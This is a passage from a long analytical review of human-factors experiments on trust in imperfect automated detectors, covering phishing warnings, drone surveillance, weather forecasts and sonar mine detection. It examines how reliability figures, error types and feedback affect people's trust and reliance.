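Jing Chen (not the Chen of the fake-website studies), Mishler and colleagues (2018), in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, ran two experiments in which people tried to spot phishing emails with the help of a detector. They varied the detector's reliability, whether they described it to participants and whether they gave participants feedback, using both easy and difficult emails. They measured trust through ratings and behaviour. Chen, Proctor and Li (2016) set out the project in *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context*, where they defined the behavioural measure as whether participants complied with the detector's warnings.

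Feedback improved calibration on both measures. The stated reliability figure raised only the trust ratings. That increase is not clearly a benefit, because a figure that improved calibration would raise trust in a reliable detector and lower it in an unreliable one.

A reliability figure might change what people say about a detector, perhaps because disclosing its errors makes it seem more honest, without changing what they do. Participants without feedback didn't know their own accuracy, so even those who believed the figure had little reason to act on it.

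The detector's reliability strongly affected participants' performance, but Chen and colleagues found that the benefit of a better detector may depend on how difficult the task is. Some dependence is inevitable, because if a person judges 90% of easy emails but only 60% of difficult ones correctly, copying a detector that is right 90% of the time on both raises her accuracy by 30 percentage points on the difficult emails and leaves it unchanged on the easy ones.

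### When all the errors are of one kind

A larger experiment also varied the type of error. Chen, Mishler and Hu (2021), in *Automation Error Type and Methods of Communicating Automation Reliability Affect Trust*, recruited 510 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person classified 20 emails as phishing or legitimate, with a recommendation from a detector that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. The detector's errors were all false alarms for some participants and all misses for others. Participants learned its reliability from an exact percentage or from immediate feedback, and rated their trust at the end.

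These detectors differed more than their reliability figures suggest. The table shows the results each would have produced if exactly half of the emails were phishing.

| Detector | Emails flagged | Flags that are right | Emails passed | Passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, false alarms only | 12 | 83% | 8 | 100% |
| 90%, misses only | 8 | 100% | 12 | 83% |
| 60%, false alarms only | 18 | 56% | 2 | 100% |
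| 60%, misses only | 2 | 100% | 18 | 56% |

A user who knows only that the miss-prone detector in the last row is "60% reliable" cannot tell that its rare warnings are always right. This ambiguity might help explain why stating a detector's reliability has so little effect on users' behaviour. Later experiments on drone surveillance compared other figures that users could be given.

Participants made more accurate decisions with the more reliable detector and when they had feedback. Neither the stated reliability nor the type of error affected the accuracy of their decisions on its own. False alarms lowered participants' rate of agreement with the detector more than misses did. With the 60% detector, participants agreed with the miss-prone version more than its reliability warranted, and feedback reduced this excess. Trust ratings showed a similar pattern.

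### Why a missed phishing email is harder to notice

A phishing email is written to look legitimate. If the detector passes it and it also fools the user, the user has no reason to look again. A false alarm often involves an email that the user can see is harmless, such as a colleague's reply about a meeting the user remembers. A miss may come to light only weeks later, when someone uses a stolen password, and the victim may never connect the theft with the email.

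Suppose a user working alone spots six of ten phishing emails and correctly passes nine of ten legitimate ones. The detector with 60% accuracy makes eight errors in 20 emails. If all eight are false alarms, she will disagree with about seven of them. If all eight are misses, she will disagree with about five and make the same mistake on the other three. She therefore has less evidence against the detector that misses phishing emails, even though it is wrong just as often.

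This also means that the agreement rate doesn't measure trust alone. If the same user ignored the detector, she would still agree with the miss-prone version on 67% of the emails and with the false-alarm-prone version on 43%. People who tend to assume that emails are legitimate will agree more with a detector that tends to classify them as legitimate, whether or not they trust it.

Feedback can also change how often a user agrees with a detector she ignores. If feedback teaches her to spot nine phishing emails out of ten instead of six, her agreement with the miss-prone detector will fall from 67% to 58%. Chen and colleagues found that feedback made people more accurate, so part of the apparent improvement in calibration may have been better phishing detection. The trust ratings make it more likely that people's opinions of the detector changed as well.

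Misses can be at least as noticeable as false alarms. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, cite Madhavan and colleagues (2006), who suggested that a miss can severely damage trust when the user could easily have spotted the danger. They also cite Rice and McCarley (2011), who found that false alarms harmed performance and use of a detector more than misses did, even when both were equally conspicuous on the screen. False alarms may therefore be easier to notice or remember for reasons beyond how conspicuous they are.

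### Should a poor detector err towards false alarms?

Chen and colleagues recommend showing users both a reliability figure and feedback if the detector is reliable. If it is unreliable and the designer must choose between false alarms and misses, they consider false alarms preferable. They reason that false alarms lead people to agree less with an unreliable detector, whereas misses leave people too trusting of it.

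The advice makes sense for the detectors in the experiment but is hard to apply to a real inbox. If 1% of emails are phishing, a detector that errs only by missing attacks can't be 60% reliable, because even one that never raised an alarm would be right 99% of the time, as with the airport bags.

A fairer comparison keeps the error rates from the table, where the 60% detectors either flag 80% of legitimate emails or miss 80% of phishing emails. In 10,000 emails with 100 attacks among them, the false-alarm-prone detector would flag 7,920 harmless emails and miss no attacks, while the miss-prone detector would miss 80 attacks and flag no harmless emails. For someone who always followed the detector, the false-alarm-prone one would be the better choice only if a miss did more than 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. This is plausible if a false alarm takes only a glance to deal with and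 a miss empties a bank account, but less so if each false alarm means deleting a customer's order.

Hardly anyone would follow that detector for long, since only about 1.2% of its alarms would be right. Users who ignored it would have to find the attacks themselves, and people are bad at finding rare ones. In the email experiment in *Hacking The Human* (2018), attacks that made up 1% of emails were significantly more likely to succeed than more common ones. The researchers call this a prevalence paradox, because a filter that removes most attacks makes people worse at catching those that remain. This is also a problem for a miss-prone detector, because its users have to find most of the attacks themselves.

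If a poor detector must stay in use, feedback seems a better remedy than extra false alarms, because it directly reduced users' excess agreement with the detector. But feedback requires someone to know which emails are phishing, and nobody labels the emails in an ordinary inbox.

### More use of a detector without higher trust ratings

In a factory-inspection task, feedback changed how much people used a detector but not how much they said they trusted it. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, asked 80 students in Tel Aviv to pick out faulty products by judging the lengths of bars on a screen. Half the products were faulty. Each correct decision raised a student's chance of winning a small cash prize in a lottery, and each mistake lowered it.

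On their own, the students had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.79. Half of them then worked with a detector that was more sensitive than they were (d′ of 2.6, 90% of verdicts correct), and the other half with a less sensitive one (d′ of 1.05, 70% correct). Everyone practised with their detector for 80 trials with feedback. For the next 200 trials, only half of each group continued to receive feedback.

Students who used the better detector with feedback reached a joint sensitivity of 2.5, close to the detector's sensitivity alone. A separate group that used it without feedback reached only 2.0, not significantly better than the students' unaided 1.79. Students with the worse detector reached only 1.6 with or without feedback, significantly below their unaided level. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that people use good detectors too little and bad ones too much, and that feedback corrects only the underuse.

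Their own measurements allow a kinder reading of the students with the worse detector. The researchers recorded how far students shifted their cutoff towards rejecting a product after a red cue and towards passing it after a green one. Together, these shifts make up the gap that Meyer and Kuchar use to measure trust. If a student's errors are unrelated to the detector's, the best gap in this task is

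2 × ln(PPV / (1 − PPV)) / d′

where PPV is the detector's positive predictive value (here equal to its negative predictive value) and d′ is the student's own sensitivity.

| Detector | Best gap | Students with feedback | Students without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% correct | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 70% correct | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

On this measure, students with feedback gave both detectors roughly the right weight, and students without feedback gave both too little. Even the worse detector carried some information, and a student who used it perfectly would have reached a sensitivity of about 2.0, so giving it too much weight does not easily explain the fall to 1.6. Students may have looked less carefully once they had help, grown tired over 200 trials, or followed the detector inconsistently.

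Feedback did not affect trust ratings. After the 200 trials, they averaged 3.4 out of 5 with feedback and 3.3 without it for the better detector, and 2.1 and 2.4 for the worse one. According to the article's abstract, feedback increased trust, but the results show no such effect. In the phishing experiments, by contrast, feedback improved the calibration of ratings too. The difference is probably because all the students here had already seen 80 verdicts with the right answers in the practice session, so they knew which kind of detector they had and further feedback could do little to change their opinion of it.

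Wiczorek and Meyer also tested the popular explanation that people underuse detectors because they compare their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves and go with whichever is higher. After practice, trust in the better detector averaged 3.35 and self-confidence 3.48. The difference was not significant, although the detector was clearly better than the students, which looks like overconfidence or undertrust. But students who trusted the worse detector less than themselves still used it, and self-confidence did not predict how much students used either detector. Students with higher trust after practice later relied more on green cues (a correlation of 0.31) but did not comply more with red ones.

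The researchers suspect that students treated the detector as a teammate and so felt obliged to take some of its advice and to contribute something themselves. They compare this with a study of advice between people, in which even experts accepted about 20% of novices' suggestions. The idea fits the students' behaviour reasonably well, but the experiment did not test it.

### Wording the reliability statement

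Even if stating a detector's accuracy has little effect on behaviour, the wording might matter. "Right 90% of the time" and "wrong 10% of the time" are equivalent, but people often react more strongly to the second, which mentions a loss. Li and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with 30 people, most of them students. A self-driving car approached a foggy junction and recommended either braking or driving on, and the participant had seven seconds to choose.

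The recommendations were right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group. Before each of 16 drives, the screen showed a statement about the system's reliability in words rather than numbers. For the 75% system, the positive version described "a relatively high chance" of success and the negative version a relatively low chance of failure.

Wording made no significant difference to trust ratings, which averaged 3.47 out of 5 after positive statements and 3.56 after negative ones. Several participants noticed no difference between the versions. One had grown numb to the statements by the last few drives, and another wanted to know exactly what the adverbs meant. The study had only 30 participants and used vague statements, so the result is weak evidence of how people would react to "90% right" and "10% wrong".

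Actual reliability mattered much more. Trust ratings averaged 4.05, 3.40 and 3.09 in the three groups, from most to least reliable. Participants followed 100%, 76% and 52% of the recommendations, respectively. These compliance rates closely match the systems' reliability, but they may reflect what participants could see for themselves more than their trust. Participants made the right choice in 98% of drives, and anyone who chose correctly by looking at the road would follow a 75% reliable system about 75% of the time.

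Unlike the phishing participants, these drivers gave lower trust ratings in the situations designed to produce misses. In these situations a pedestrian was visible at the junction, and hitting a pedestrian is much worse than stopping when no one is there. The difference was small (3.46 against 3.57) and almost as large in the group whose system never made a mistake, so the pedestrian's presence, rather than the type of error, may have lowered trust.

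### Trust that people bring with them

People usually have expectations of a detector before they first use it. In Short's (2026) master's thesis, *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, students received snow forecasts and decided whether to close a school. They were to close it if at least six inches would fall, so a forecast of six inches or more worked like an alarm. The forecasts pointed to the right decision 70% of the time for some students and 90% for others. Short gave them no reliability figure, but after each decision they learned how much snow had fallen and whether the forecast had been a good guide.

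Trust was fairly high in both groups. Among the 202 students analyzed in the first experiment, reliability had no significant effect on initial trust in each forecast. Only their overall rating after a block of ten forecasts was higher for the more reliable service, by about a third of a point on a six-point scale. In a second experiment with 163 students, the errors came from faulty calculations rather than unpredictable weather. Trust was again high at both reliability levels and increased somewhat with reliability.

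Students had noticed the errors. In the first experiment, those with the 70% service estimated on average that it was wrong 32% of the time, and those with the 90% service estimated 16%. They also reported that they usually trust weather forecasts "quite a bit". Their long experience with forecasts probably affected their trust more than the ten new ones did, and people may forgive errors about snow more readily than errors about fraud.

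Students followed about 85% of the forecasts from the 70% service and about 90% from the 90% service. Short argues that people should rely on a system in proportion to its reliability, and so considers 85% much too high. That principle is probability matching, which leads to fewer correct decisions here too. Following a random 85% of the 70% service's forecasts would give the right decision only 64% of the time, compared with 70% for following them all. Students would therefore have made more correct decisions by following both services more often, which fits Short's finding that students with the 90% service were significantly less accurate than its forecasts.

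In half of the trials, students also saw the weather data behind the forecast. Forecasts were equally accurate with or without the data, and the data could not reveal a forecast's errors. Even so, in the first experiment, seeing the data raised students' trust in individual forecasts by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and 55% of them thought that forecasts with data were more accurate. Students made worse decisions when they had the data.

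Explanations have been more useful in phishing warnings, where users can check them against the email, which they can't do with a reliability figure. *Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?* (2025) tested warnings on 750 people, with explanations written by people or by two language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Well-constructed explanations from the models reduced susceptibility to phishing at least as well as human-written ones. Explanations that pointed to suspicious features worked better against real phishing, while those that described what would have changed the verdict reduced false positives.

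## Drone surveillance: which accuracy figure users are given

Two phishing detectors with the same reliability can make opposite kinds of error, and other accuracy figures would show this difference. In a 2019 experiment, Du and colleagues gave people either a detector's overall accuracy, its two predictive values, or its hit and correct-rejection rates.

They suspected that earlier experiments on disclosing accuracy had conflicting results because the researchers had disclosed different figures. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), for example, gave some participants the positive predictive value of a device for telling friendly soldiers from possible enemies, and those participants relied on the device more appropriately. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) gave people a hit rate, in phrases such as "slightly under 100%", and found no sign that it helped.

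Du and colleagues argue that an accuracy figure is most useful if it treats alarms and silence separately and users can act on it without further calculation. Overall accuracy combines alarms and silence in one number. Hit and correct-rejection rates separate them, but users must still apply Bayes' rule with the base rate to find out how likely an alarm is to be correct. Predictive values meet both conditions, so the researchers expected them to work best.

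### Steering and searching at once

The 60 participants were university students, who earned $10 plus a bonus of up to $5 for a good score. Each student controlled a simulated swarm of drones for 100 ten-second trials. To keep the swarm level, the student used a joystick to hold a drifting green circle on a crosshair. In each trial, the drones also sent back four new photographs. In 30% of trials, one photograph showed a person, whom the student had to report as a threat. A simulated detector announced "Danger" if it flagged a threat and otherwise stayed silent.

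The photographs were on a separate screen. To check the detector, a student had to leave the steering screen, wait half a second, look through the photographs and wait again to return, while the circle drifted. The photographs contained no decoys, so a careful look would normally show whether the detector was right.

Students earned up to ten points per trial for steering. They earned five points for a correct decision about the photographs, minus half a point for each second they took to report a real threat, and nothing for a wrong decision.

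Each student completed 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a stronger one, in an order that varied between students. The table shows the outcomes and the accuracy figures calculated from them.

| | Weaker detector (d′ = 1.5) | Stronger detector (d′ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 13 | 14 |
| Misses | 2 | 1 |
| False alarms | 11 | 4 |
| Correct rejections | 24 | 31 |
| **Overall accuracy** | 37/50 = 74% | 45/50 = 90% |
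| **Positive predictive value** | 13/24 = 54% | 14/18 = 78% |
| **Negative predictive value** | 24/26 = 92% | 31/32 = 97% |
| **Hit rate** | 13/15 = 87% | 14/15 = 93% |
| **Correct-rejection rate** | 24/35 = 69% | 31/35 = 89% |

The weaker detector's overall accuracy was 74%, but this figure doesn't show how reliable each of its verdicts was. The detector was right 92% of the time when it raised no alarm, but only slightly more than half the time when it raised one.

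Twenty students received each kind of figure. The researchers explained what their figure meant, had them calculate it from an example and kept its current value on the screen. The researchers didn't reveal the base rate. After every trial, students learned whether their decision had been right.

### Similar trust, different behaviour

The researchers counted compliance and reliance only when a student followed the detector without looking at the photographs.

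| | Given overall accuracy | Given predictive values | Given hit and correct-rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weaker detector** | | | |
| Trust rating (0–100) | 53 | 53 | 59 |
| Compliance | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Reliance | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Points per trial (of 15) | 10.6 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| **Stronger detector** | | | |
| Trust rating (0–100) | 77 | 72 | 70 |
| Compliance | 58% | 48% | 55% |
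| Reliance | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Points per trial (of 15) | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.4 |

Trust ratings were 11 to 23 points higher for the stronger detector. They did not differ significantly between the three kinds of accuracy figure, but reliance did. With the weaker detector, students who knew the predictive values relied on its silence about twice as often as the others. Students given hit and correct-rejection rates trusted the weaker detector slightly more on average than the others did, but relied on it least.

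These students also scored significantly fewer points than both other groups. The three groups were about equally accurate at detecting threats, so the difference came from steering. Students given predictive values and students given overall accuracy had similar total scores.

Du and colleagues suggest that trust ratings may not have differed because everyone could see how well the detector performed, or because a single scale was too crude. A more specific problem with the scale is that students gave one rating for both of the detector's verdicts. A student who knows the weaker detector's predictive values has reason to trust it more when it reports no threat and less when it raises an alarm, and these effects can cancel out in a single rating. With only 20 students per accuracy figure, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

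Reliance may have differed because students read whatever figure they were given as a predictive value. When the weaker detector is silent, it is right 92% of the time. A student who mistook its correct-rejection rate of 69% for that figure would check too often, and so would one who used the overall accuracy of 74%. Reliance followed the same order, at 38% for students given the correct-rejection rate, 47% for those given overall accuracy and 84% for those given predictive values. The same mistake would make alarms seem more reliable than they were (87% or 74% instead of 54%), and compliance was higher in those two groups, though not significantly. Du and colleagues don't report asking students how they understood the figures.

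### How often students should have checked

Du and colleagues judged the students' behaviour against the predictive values, which they regard as "the gold standard of optimal behaviors". They reason that if silence is right 92% of the time, a user should rely on 92 silences in 100 and check the other 8. By this standard, 84% reliance is nearly ideal.

This standard has the same flaw as the advice to the airport officer, because the user cannot tell which eight of the cases without an alert contain a threat. If she has no other information, any reason to check one case without an alert is a reason to check them all. Checking in proportion to the chance of error is probability matching, but the best policy is either to always check or to never check, depending on the payoffs.

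Schuler's 2024 dissertation supplies the missing calculation. Under the rule he sets out, a user should check when the probability of a threat, p, lies between C_check / C_miss and 1 − C_check / C_FA. In the drone task, either kind of error forfeits five points, so both error costs are 5. To estimate the cost of checking, he ran the same task with 125 students and compared steering scores in trials with and without a check. Students scored 3.97 points less when they checked, so checking pays only if

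p > 3.97 / 5 ≈ 0.79 and p < 1 − 3.97 / 5 ≈ 0.21

where p is the probability of a threat. No probability meets both conditions, so checking never pays at this price. In fact, it can pay in this game only if it costs less than 2.5 points. Du and colleagues' students should therefore have relied on every silence and complied with every alarm, since more than half of each detector's alarms were right.

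The estimate of 3.97 points is rough, because students who checked more may also have been worse at steering, and students steered better as the session went on. The 2019 data give another estimate. In Schuler's reanalysis, the same 60 students checked in about 55% of trials with the weaker detector and 30% with the stronger one. They earned 1.1 more steering points per trial with the stronger detector, or about 4.4 points for each check avoided.

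Each check loses a student 3.97 steering points. When the weaker detector is silent, a student who relies on it earns 4.6 points on average (0.92 × 5), while one who checks earns about 1.0 (5 − 3.97), ignoring the deduction for slow reports. A student who follows the matching standard checks a random 8 of every 100 silences, which loses her about 32 steering points and gains her about 3 detection points.

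After an alarm from the weaker detector, complying earns about 2.7 points and checking earns 1.0, so a needless check loses about 1.7 points. A needless check after silence loses about 3.6, roughly twice as much. This difference helps explain how students given predictive values got the highest average score despite the lowest compliance. They checked about three-quarters of the weaker detector's alarms but skipped most checks after silence.

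Acting on the weaker detector's alarms was only slightly better than ignoring them. A correct report lost half a point for each second the student took to make it, so a student who took more than about 1.5 seconds would have done at least as well by ignoring the alarms.

If users lost 60 points for a missed threat instead of 5, checking when the detector is silent would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a threat exceeded 3.97/60, or 6.6%. When the weaker detector is silent, a threat is present 7.7% of the time, so the user should now check every silence. For the stronger detector the figure is 3.1%, so the user should still check none. A user who followed the matching standard with the weaker detector would check 8% of the silences and miss about 92% of the threats that occur during them.

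In one of Schuler's examples, checking an alarm is worthwhile when the predictive value is between 25% and 75%. He says that users in this range should comply at a rate that matches the predictive value and check the remaining alarms, but his equations imply that they should check every alarm.

Some students also told the researchers that steering was fairly boring and that they preferred to look at the photographs. Checking was partly a reward for them, so the points they lost by checking overstate its downside.

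### Averages that look like matching

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) described probability matching, in which people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are correct. Just under 10% of their participants instead responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none. The proportions of matchers and extreme responders look very different in the drone task. Schuler and Yang (2023), in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, gave 41 students a detector whose alarms were right 70% of the time and whose silence was right 84% of the time, without disclosing either figure. Over 100 trials, average compliance with alarms rose from 29% to 54%, and average reliance on silence rose from 44% to 65%. Both averages moved towards the detector's actual accuracy, as if the students were learning to match.

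By the last 25 trials, 31 of the 41 students were complying with more than 90% or less than 10% of alarms, and 26 were similarly consistent when the detector was silent. Schuler and Yang conclude that most people eventually either follow a detector or discard it. "Discard" may be the wrong word, because a student who checked every alarm also had a compliance rate of zero. In a later experiment, Schuler counted students who checked alarms separately from those who ignored them. Of the 50 students whose alarms were right 57% or 67% of the time, 15 were checking at least 90% of alarms by the end, and none were ignoring that many.

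Schuler's reanalysis shows similar habits in the 2019 experiment. In the second half of their trials with the weaker detector, 14 of the 20 students given predictive values relied on at least 90% of silences, so the group's 84% average does not mean that each student checked 16%. Eleven of the 20 checked at least 90% of alarms. Most of these students had found nearly the best policy for silence, but many had settled on a poor one for alarms. Among the students given hit and correct-rejection rates, the number who checked at least 90% of silences rose from 6 in the first half to 11 in the second, even though repeated feedback showed them that silence was usually right.

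This affects how to read Schuler's meta-analysis, which pooled data from 22 articles. Compliance without checking rose with the positive predictive value (slope 0.74), and reliance without checking rose with the negative predictive value (slope 0.89). The first slope means that when alarms are ten percentage points more likely to be right, people on average comply without checking about seven points more often. The difference between the two slopes could easily be due to chance.

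A slope close to one is consistent with probability matching, but it doesn't show that individuals match. If each person switched from never complying to always complying at a different predictive value, average compliance would also rise gradually. The 22 articles in the meta-analysis include the 2019 data, so it is not fully independent support for the pattern Du and colleagues found.

### Whether any figure helps

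Every student in the 2019 experiment received some kind of figure, so the results can't show whether predictive values helped or the other figures did harm. Schuler's experiment with 125 students offers a rough comparison, because he gave them feedback but no figures. In the three groups whose detectors were right 87% to 96% of the time when they gave no alarm, reliance over the first 50 trials averaged between 20% and 53%. In the 2019 experiment, reliance was within that range for students given overall accuracy (47%) or hit and correct-rejection rates (38%), and far above it for students given predictive values (84%). The experiments used different base rates, but the comparison suggests that predictive values helped and that the other figures were about as useful as no figures.

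Schuler tested this more directly in a follow-up with 78 students. He gave one group predictive values as percentages, another group the same values as frequencies, and a third group no figure. He tried frequencies because they can make probability problems much easier. In a 1998 study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, doctors correctly worked out a test's predictive value in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given frequencies.

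All three groups used the same detector for 100 trials with feedback. Its alarms were right 67% of the time and its silence 75%.

| | No figure | Percentages | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, trials 1–25 | 33% | 30% | 27% |
| Compliance, trials 51–75 | 48% | 57% | 56% |
| Compliance, trials 76–100 | 55% | 57% | 55% |
| Reliance, trials 1–25 | 28% | 29% | 48% |
| Reliance, trials 51–75 | 35% | 50% | 57% |
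| Reliance, trials 76–100 | 42% | 51% | 54% |

Compliance, reliance and total scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Schuler concludes that information made students adapt slightly faster, because compliance levelled off by the third quarter in the groups given figures but was still rising in the group given none. He doesn't report a statistical test of this difference. The clearest effect was on individual habits, as more students relied on the detector nearly every time it was silent if they had been given frequencies.

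The follow-up probably found so little because the detector's figures were so similar. Its overall accuracy was 70%, close to both predictive values, so a student could use one number for every judgment with little error. The weaker detector in 2019 had predictive values of 54% and 92%, so a single number was misleading. Frequencies could also help these students less than they could help the doctors, who had to calculate a predictive value themselves.

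Disclosing predictive values should help most where threats are rare, as at the airport checkpoint, because the two values usually differ widely there. But predictive values are harder to provide than hit and correct-rejection rates, which a manufacturer can measure in a laboratory without knowing the base rate at each site.

### The 70% threshold

Researchers often cite 70% as the accuracy below which a detector isn't worth having. The figure comes from Wickens and Dixon's 2007 review of experiments that compared people using an imperfect aid with people working unaided. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how Wickens and Dixon derived it.

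Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies. A comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few scored 2 or −2 because people did significantly better or worse at one level of accuracy than at another that already differed from no aid. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to these scores against the aids' overall accuracy. The line crossed zero at 70% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

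The threshold is therefore an estimate of how accurate an aid must be before people perform better with it than without it, not of when they start to trust a detector or when they should obey an alarm. Schuler notes that it is close to the level where people in his meta-analysis switched from checking alarms to following them, and suggests that their checking was appropriate. But his 70% is a positive predictive value and Wickens and Dixon's is an overall accuracy, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. The weaker drone detector had an overall accuracy above 70% but a positive predictive value well below it.

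Scoring comparisons by statistical significance also discards the size of each effect and depends on how many people took part. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with effect sizes, which express the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations. Using 34 comparisons from 12 studies, they obtained

effect size = 7.11 × accuracy − 4.64

which is zero at an accuracy of 65%. When they resampled the data to gauge the uncertainty, the crossing point ranged from 39% to 72%. Accuracy explained only 24% of the variation in effect size, and positive predictive value had no reliable relationship with it.

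Effects differed widely between aids of similar accuracy. In one flight-simulator study, detectors that were right 60% of the time, and whose only errors were false alarms, lowered performance by more than two standard deviations. Equally accurate detectors whose only errors were misses lowered one measure of performance by one standard deviation and raised another by 0.4. In a visual search task, an aid with 67% accuracy improved performance by about three standard deviations. All the harmful effects came from two studies by one research group, which used similar simulated flying tasks. Rein and colleagues note that without those studies, there would be no crossing point between harm and benefit to estimate.

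Software that predicts when aircraft will come too close together could pass or fail an accuracy standard depending on how correct rejections were counted. Its accuracy exceeded 65% if it got credit for every pair of aircraft it rightly left unflagged, but it fell short of the standard without that credit. Any threshold for overall accuracy has this problem, because counting more obviously safe cases raises a detector's accuracy without making it more useful.

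Schuler's experiment with 125 students shows that overall accuracy can be a poor predictor of results. All five groups used a detector that caught 80% of threats and correctly passed 60% of harmless cases, but threats were present in 10% to 50% of trials, depending on the group. As threats became more common, the detector's overall accuracy rose from 62% to 70%. Yet students with the 62% version averaged 282 points per 25 trials, while those with the 70% version averaged 258. This is probably because rare threats made the task easier. A student who ignored the 62% version and never reported anything would have been right in 90% of trials, whereas the best policy without checking was right in only 70% of trials with the 70% version.

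People also don't change their behaviour sharply at an accuracy threshold. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put the threshold at about 75% and warn that people may keep depending on a detector below it, even when they would do better to ignore it. Well above the threshold, people often get much less from a detector than they could. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people worked with an aid that was as sensitive as the stronger drone detector (d′ = 3) and gave a certainty level for each verdict. They used its advice so inefficiently that their results approached those of the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled. Pairs of people working together combined their judgements much better.

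## Sonar mine detection: telling users the false-alarm rate

A ship's crew rarely knows how many mines lie ahead, so a mine detector's false-alarm rate is easier to supply than its predictive values. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested whether telling people this rate changes how much they trust a mine detector and how they use it.

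Navies search for mines with sonar, and modern sonars produce a great many detailed images of the sea floor. Other objects the size of a mine can look like one in these images. Automated target recognition systems help operators by marking objects that resemble mines. Because a missed mine can do so much harm, designers usually set these systems to raise alarms readily and accept many false alarms.

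### Two settings with the same reliability

The 70 participants came from Dalhousie University in Canada and were 20 years old on average. Each played a naval commander about to sail into uncharted waters. They looked at sonar images, half of which contained a synthetic mine, and clicked either on the spot where they thought a mine lay or on a box labelled "no mine". After a practice round with feedback, they completed four blocks without feedback, two of 50 images alone and two of 100 images with an aid that drew a rectangle around each suspected mine.

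The aid had a low false-alarm rate in one block and a high one in the other, and the order varied between participants. The researchers adjusted the number of misses so that the aid was right on 83% of images in both blocks.

| Per 100 images | Low false-alarm rate | High false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 39 | 45 |
| Misses | 11 | 5 |
| False alarms | 6 | 12 |
| Correct rejections | 44 | 38 |
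| **False-alarm rate** | 6/50 = 12% | 12/50 = 24% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 39/45 = 87% | 45/57 = 79% |
| **Negative predictive value** | 44/55 = 80% | 38/43 = 88% |

All participants heard in an introduction that the aid was imperfect and that its operators could alter the number of false alarms. They also saw an example of each of the four outcomes. Before each aided block, the researchers told one randomly chosen group whether the false-alarm rate was high or low and gave them the exact rate. They did not tell the other group.

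Informed participants trusted the aid about half a standard deviation more than uninformed participants did. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and with 70 participants the true effect could be anything from almost zero to nearly a full standard deviation. The false-alarm rate had no significant effect on trust in either group. The paper's conclusion states that false alarms reduced trust among uninformed users, but the results do not support this. The experiment first appeared in a thesis by Knocton (2020), *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System*, so the two works count as one piece of evidence.

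### Why trust stayed level

Knocton and colleagues had expected people to trust the aid less when it raised more false alarms, because false alarms tend to be more noticeable than misses. They suggest that trust may depend less on a detector's bias than on its reliability.

The predictive values offer a simpler explanation. Moving from the low setting to the high one makes an alarm about 8 percentage points less likely to be right and silence about 8 points more likely to be right. A user who gives one rating for the whole system therefore has about as much reason to raise it as to lower it. A perfectly calibrated user would report the same trust at both settings, but so would a user who hadn't noticed any difference, which is quite possible without feedback. Separate ratings for alarms and silence could have told these users apart.

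Researchers at Dalhousie later found the same thing with 50 students, who got advice from an aid that was right about 70% of the time and from a supposed human teammate. Trust in the aid fell during the session, but it did not depend on whether most of the aid's errors were false alarms or misses. Students whose aid erred mostly by missing mines grew more confident in themselves, perhaps because they found mines that the aid had not marked.

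It is also unclear whether the informed participants' higher trust was better calibrated, because a point on a trust questionnaire doesn't correspond to any particular share of correct verdicts. Higher trust would have been more accurate if the uninformed participants underestimated the aid, but less accurate if they overestimated it. The researchers could have checked by asking participants how often they thought the aid was right.

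The two settings are equally reliable only because half of the images contained a mine. If only 100 of 10,000 images did, the low setting would miss 22 mines and raise 1,188 false alarms, making it 88% reliable. The high setting would miss 10 mines and raise 2,376 false alarms, making it 76% reliable. A sailor whose trust followed reliability would then trust the high setting less, even though it could be the better choice if a missed mine might sink her ship.

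### The instructions

Besides giving a percentage, the script for informed participants explained that their commander had set the device's "sensitivity" high or low (meaning its readiness to raise an alarm, not d′), and that this also affected how many mines it might detect. This gave them reason to see the false alarms as the result of a deliberate choice, which may have raised their trust more than the percentage did. Knocton and colleagues likewise suggest that telling users the rate can be changed may help, because it gives them some idea of how the system works. But both groups had already heard in the introduction that the rate could be changed, so this can't fully explain the difference between them.

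The percentage was also misleading. According to the script, the aid would raise a false alarm on 24% or 12% of "the trials", but these were percentages of the mine-free images. False alarms occurred on only 12% or 6% of all trials, half the stated rates. At the high setting, a participant who took the script literally would have concluded that the aid was right at most 76% of the time, when it was right 83% of the time. The reported figure seems unlikely to have increased her trust unless she had expected something even worse.

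The printed script also lists the bracketed alternatives for the two settings in an inconsistent order. It puts "high" before "low" and 24% before 12%, but "fewer" before "more" for the number of mines the system may detect. That order pairs the high setting with fewer detections, but it actually found 45 of 50 mines and the low setting found 39. This may be only a printing error. If participants did hear the reversed version, they were told that the high setting was worse in both respects, and they still did not trust it significantly less.

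Stating a reliability figure also raised trust ratings in Chen and colleagues' phishing experiments. Researchers could test whether the content of such a statement matters by giving some people only the percentage, some only the explanation and some a false percentage. If all three raised trust equally, people would probably be responding to the designers' openness, or just to having been told something.

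### Readiness to report a mine

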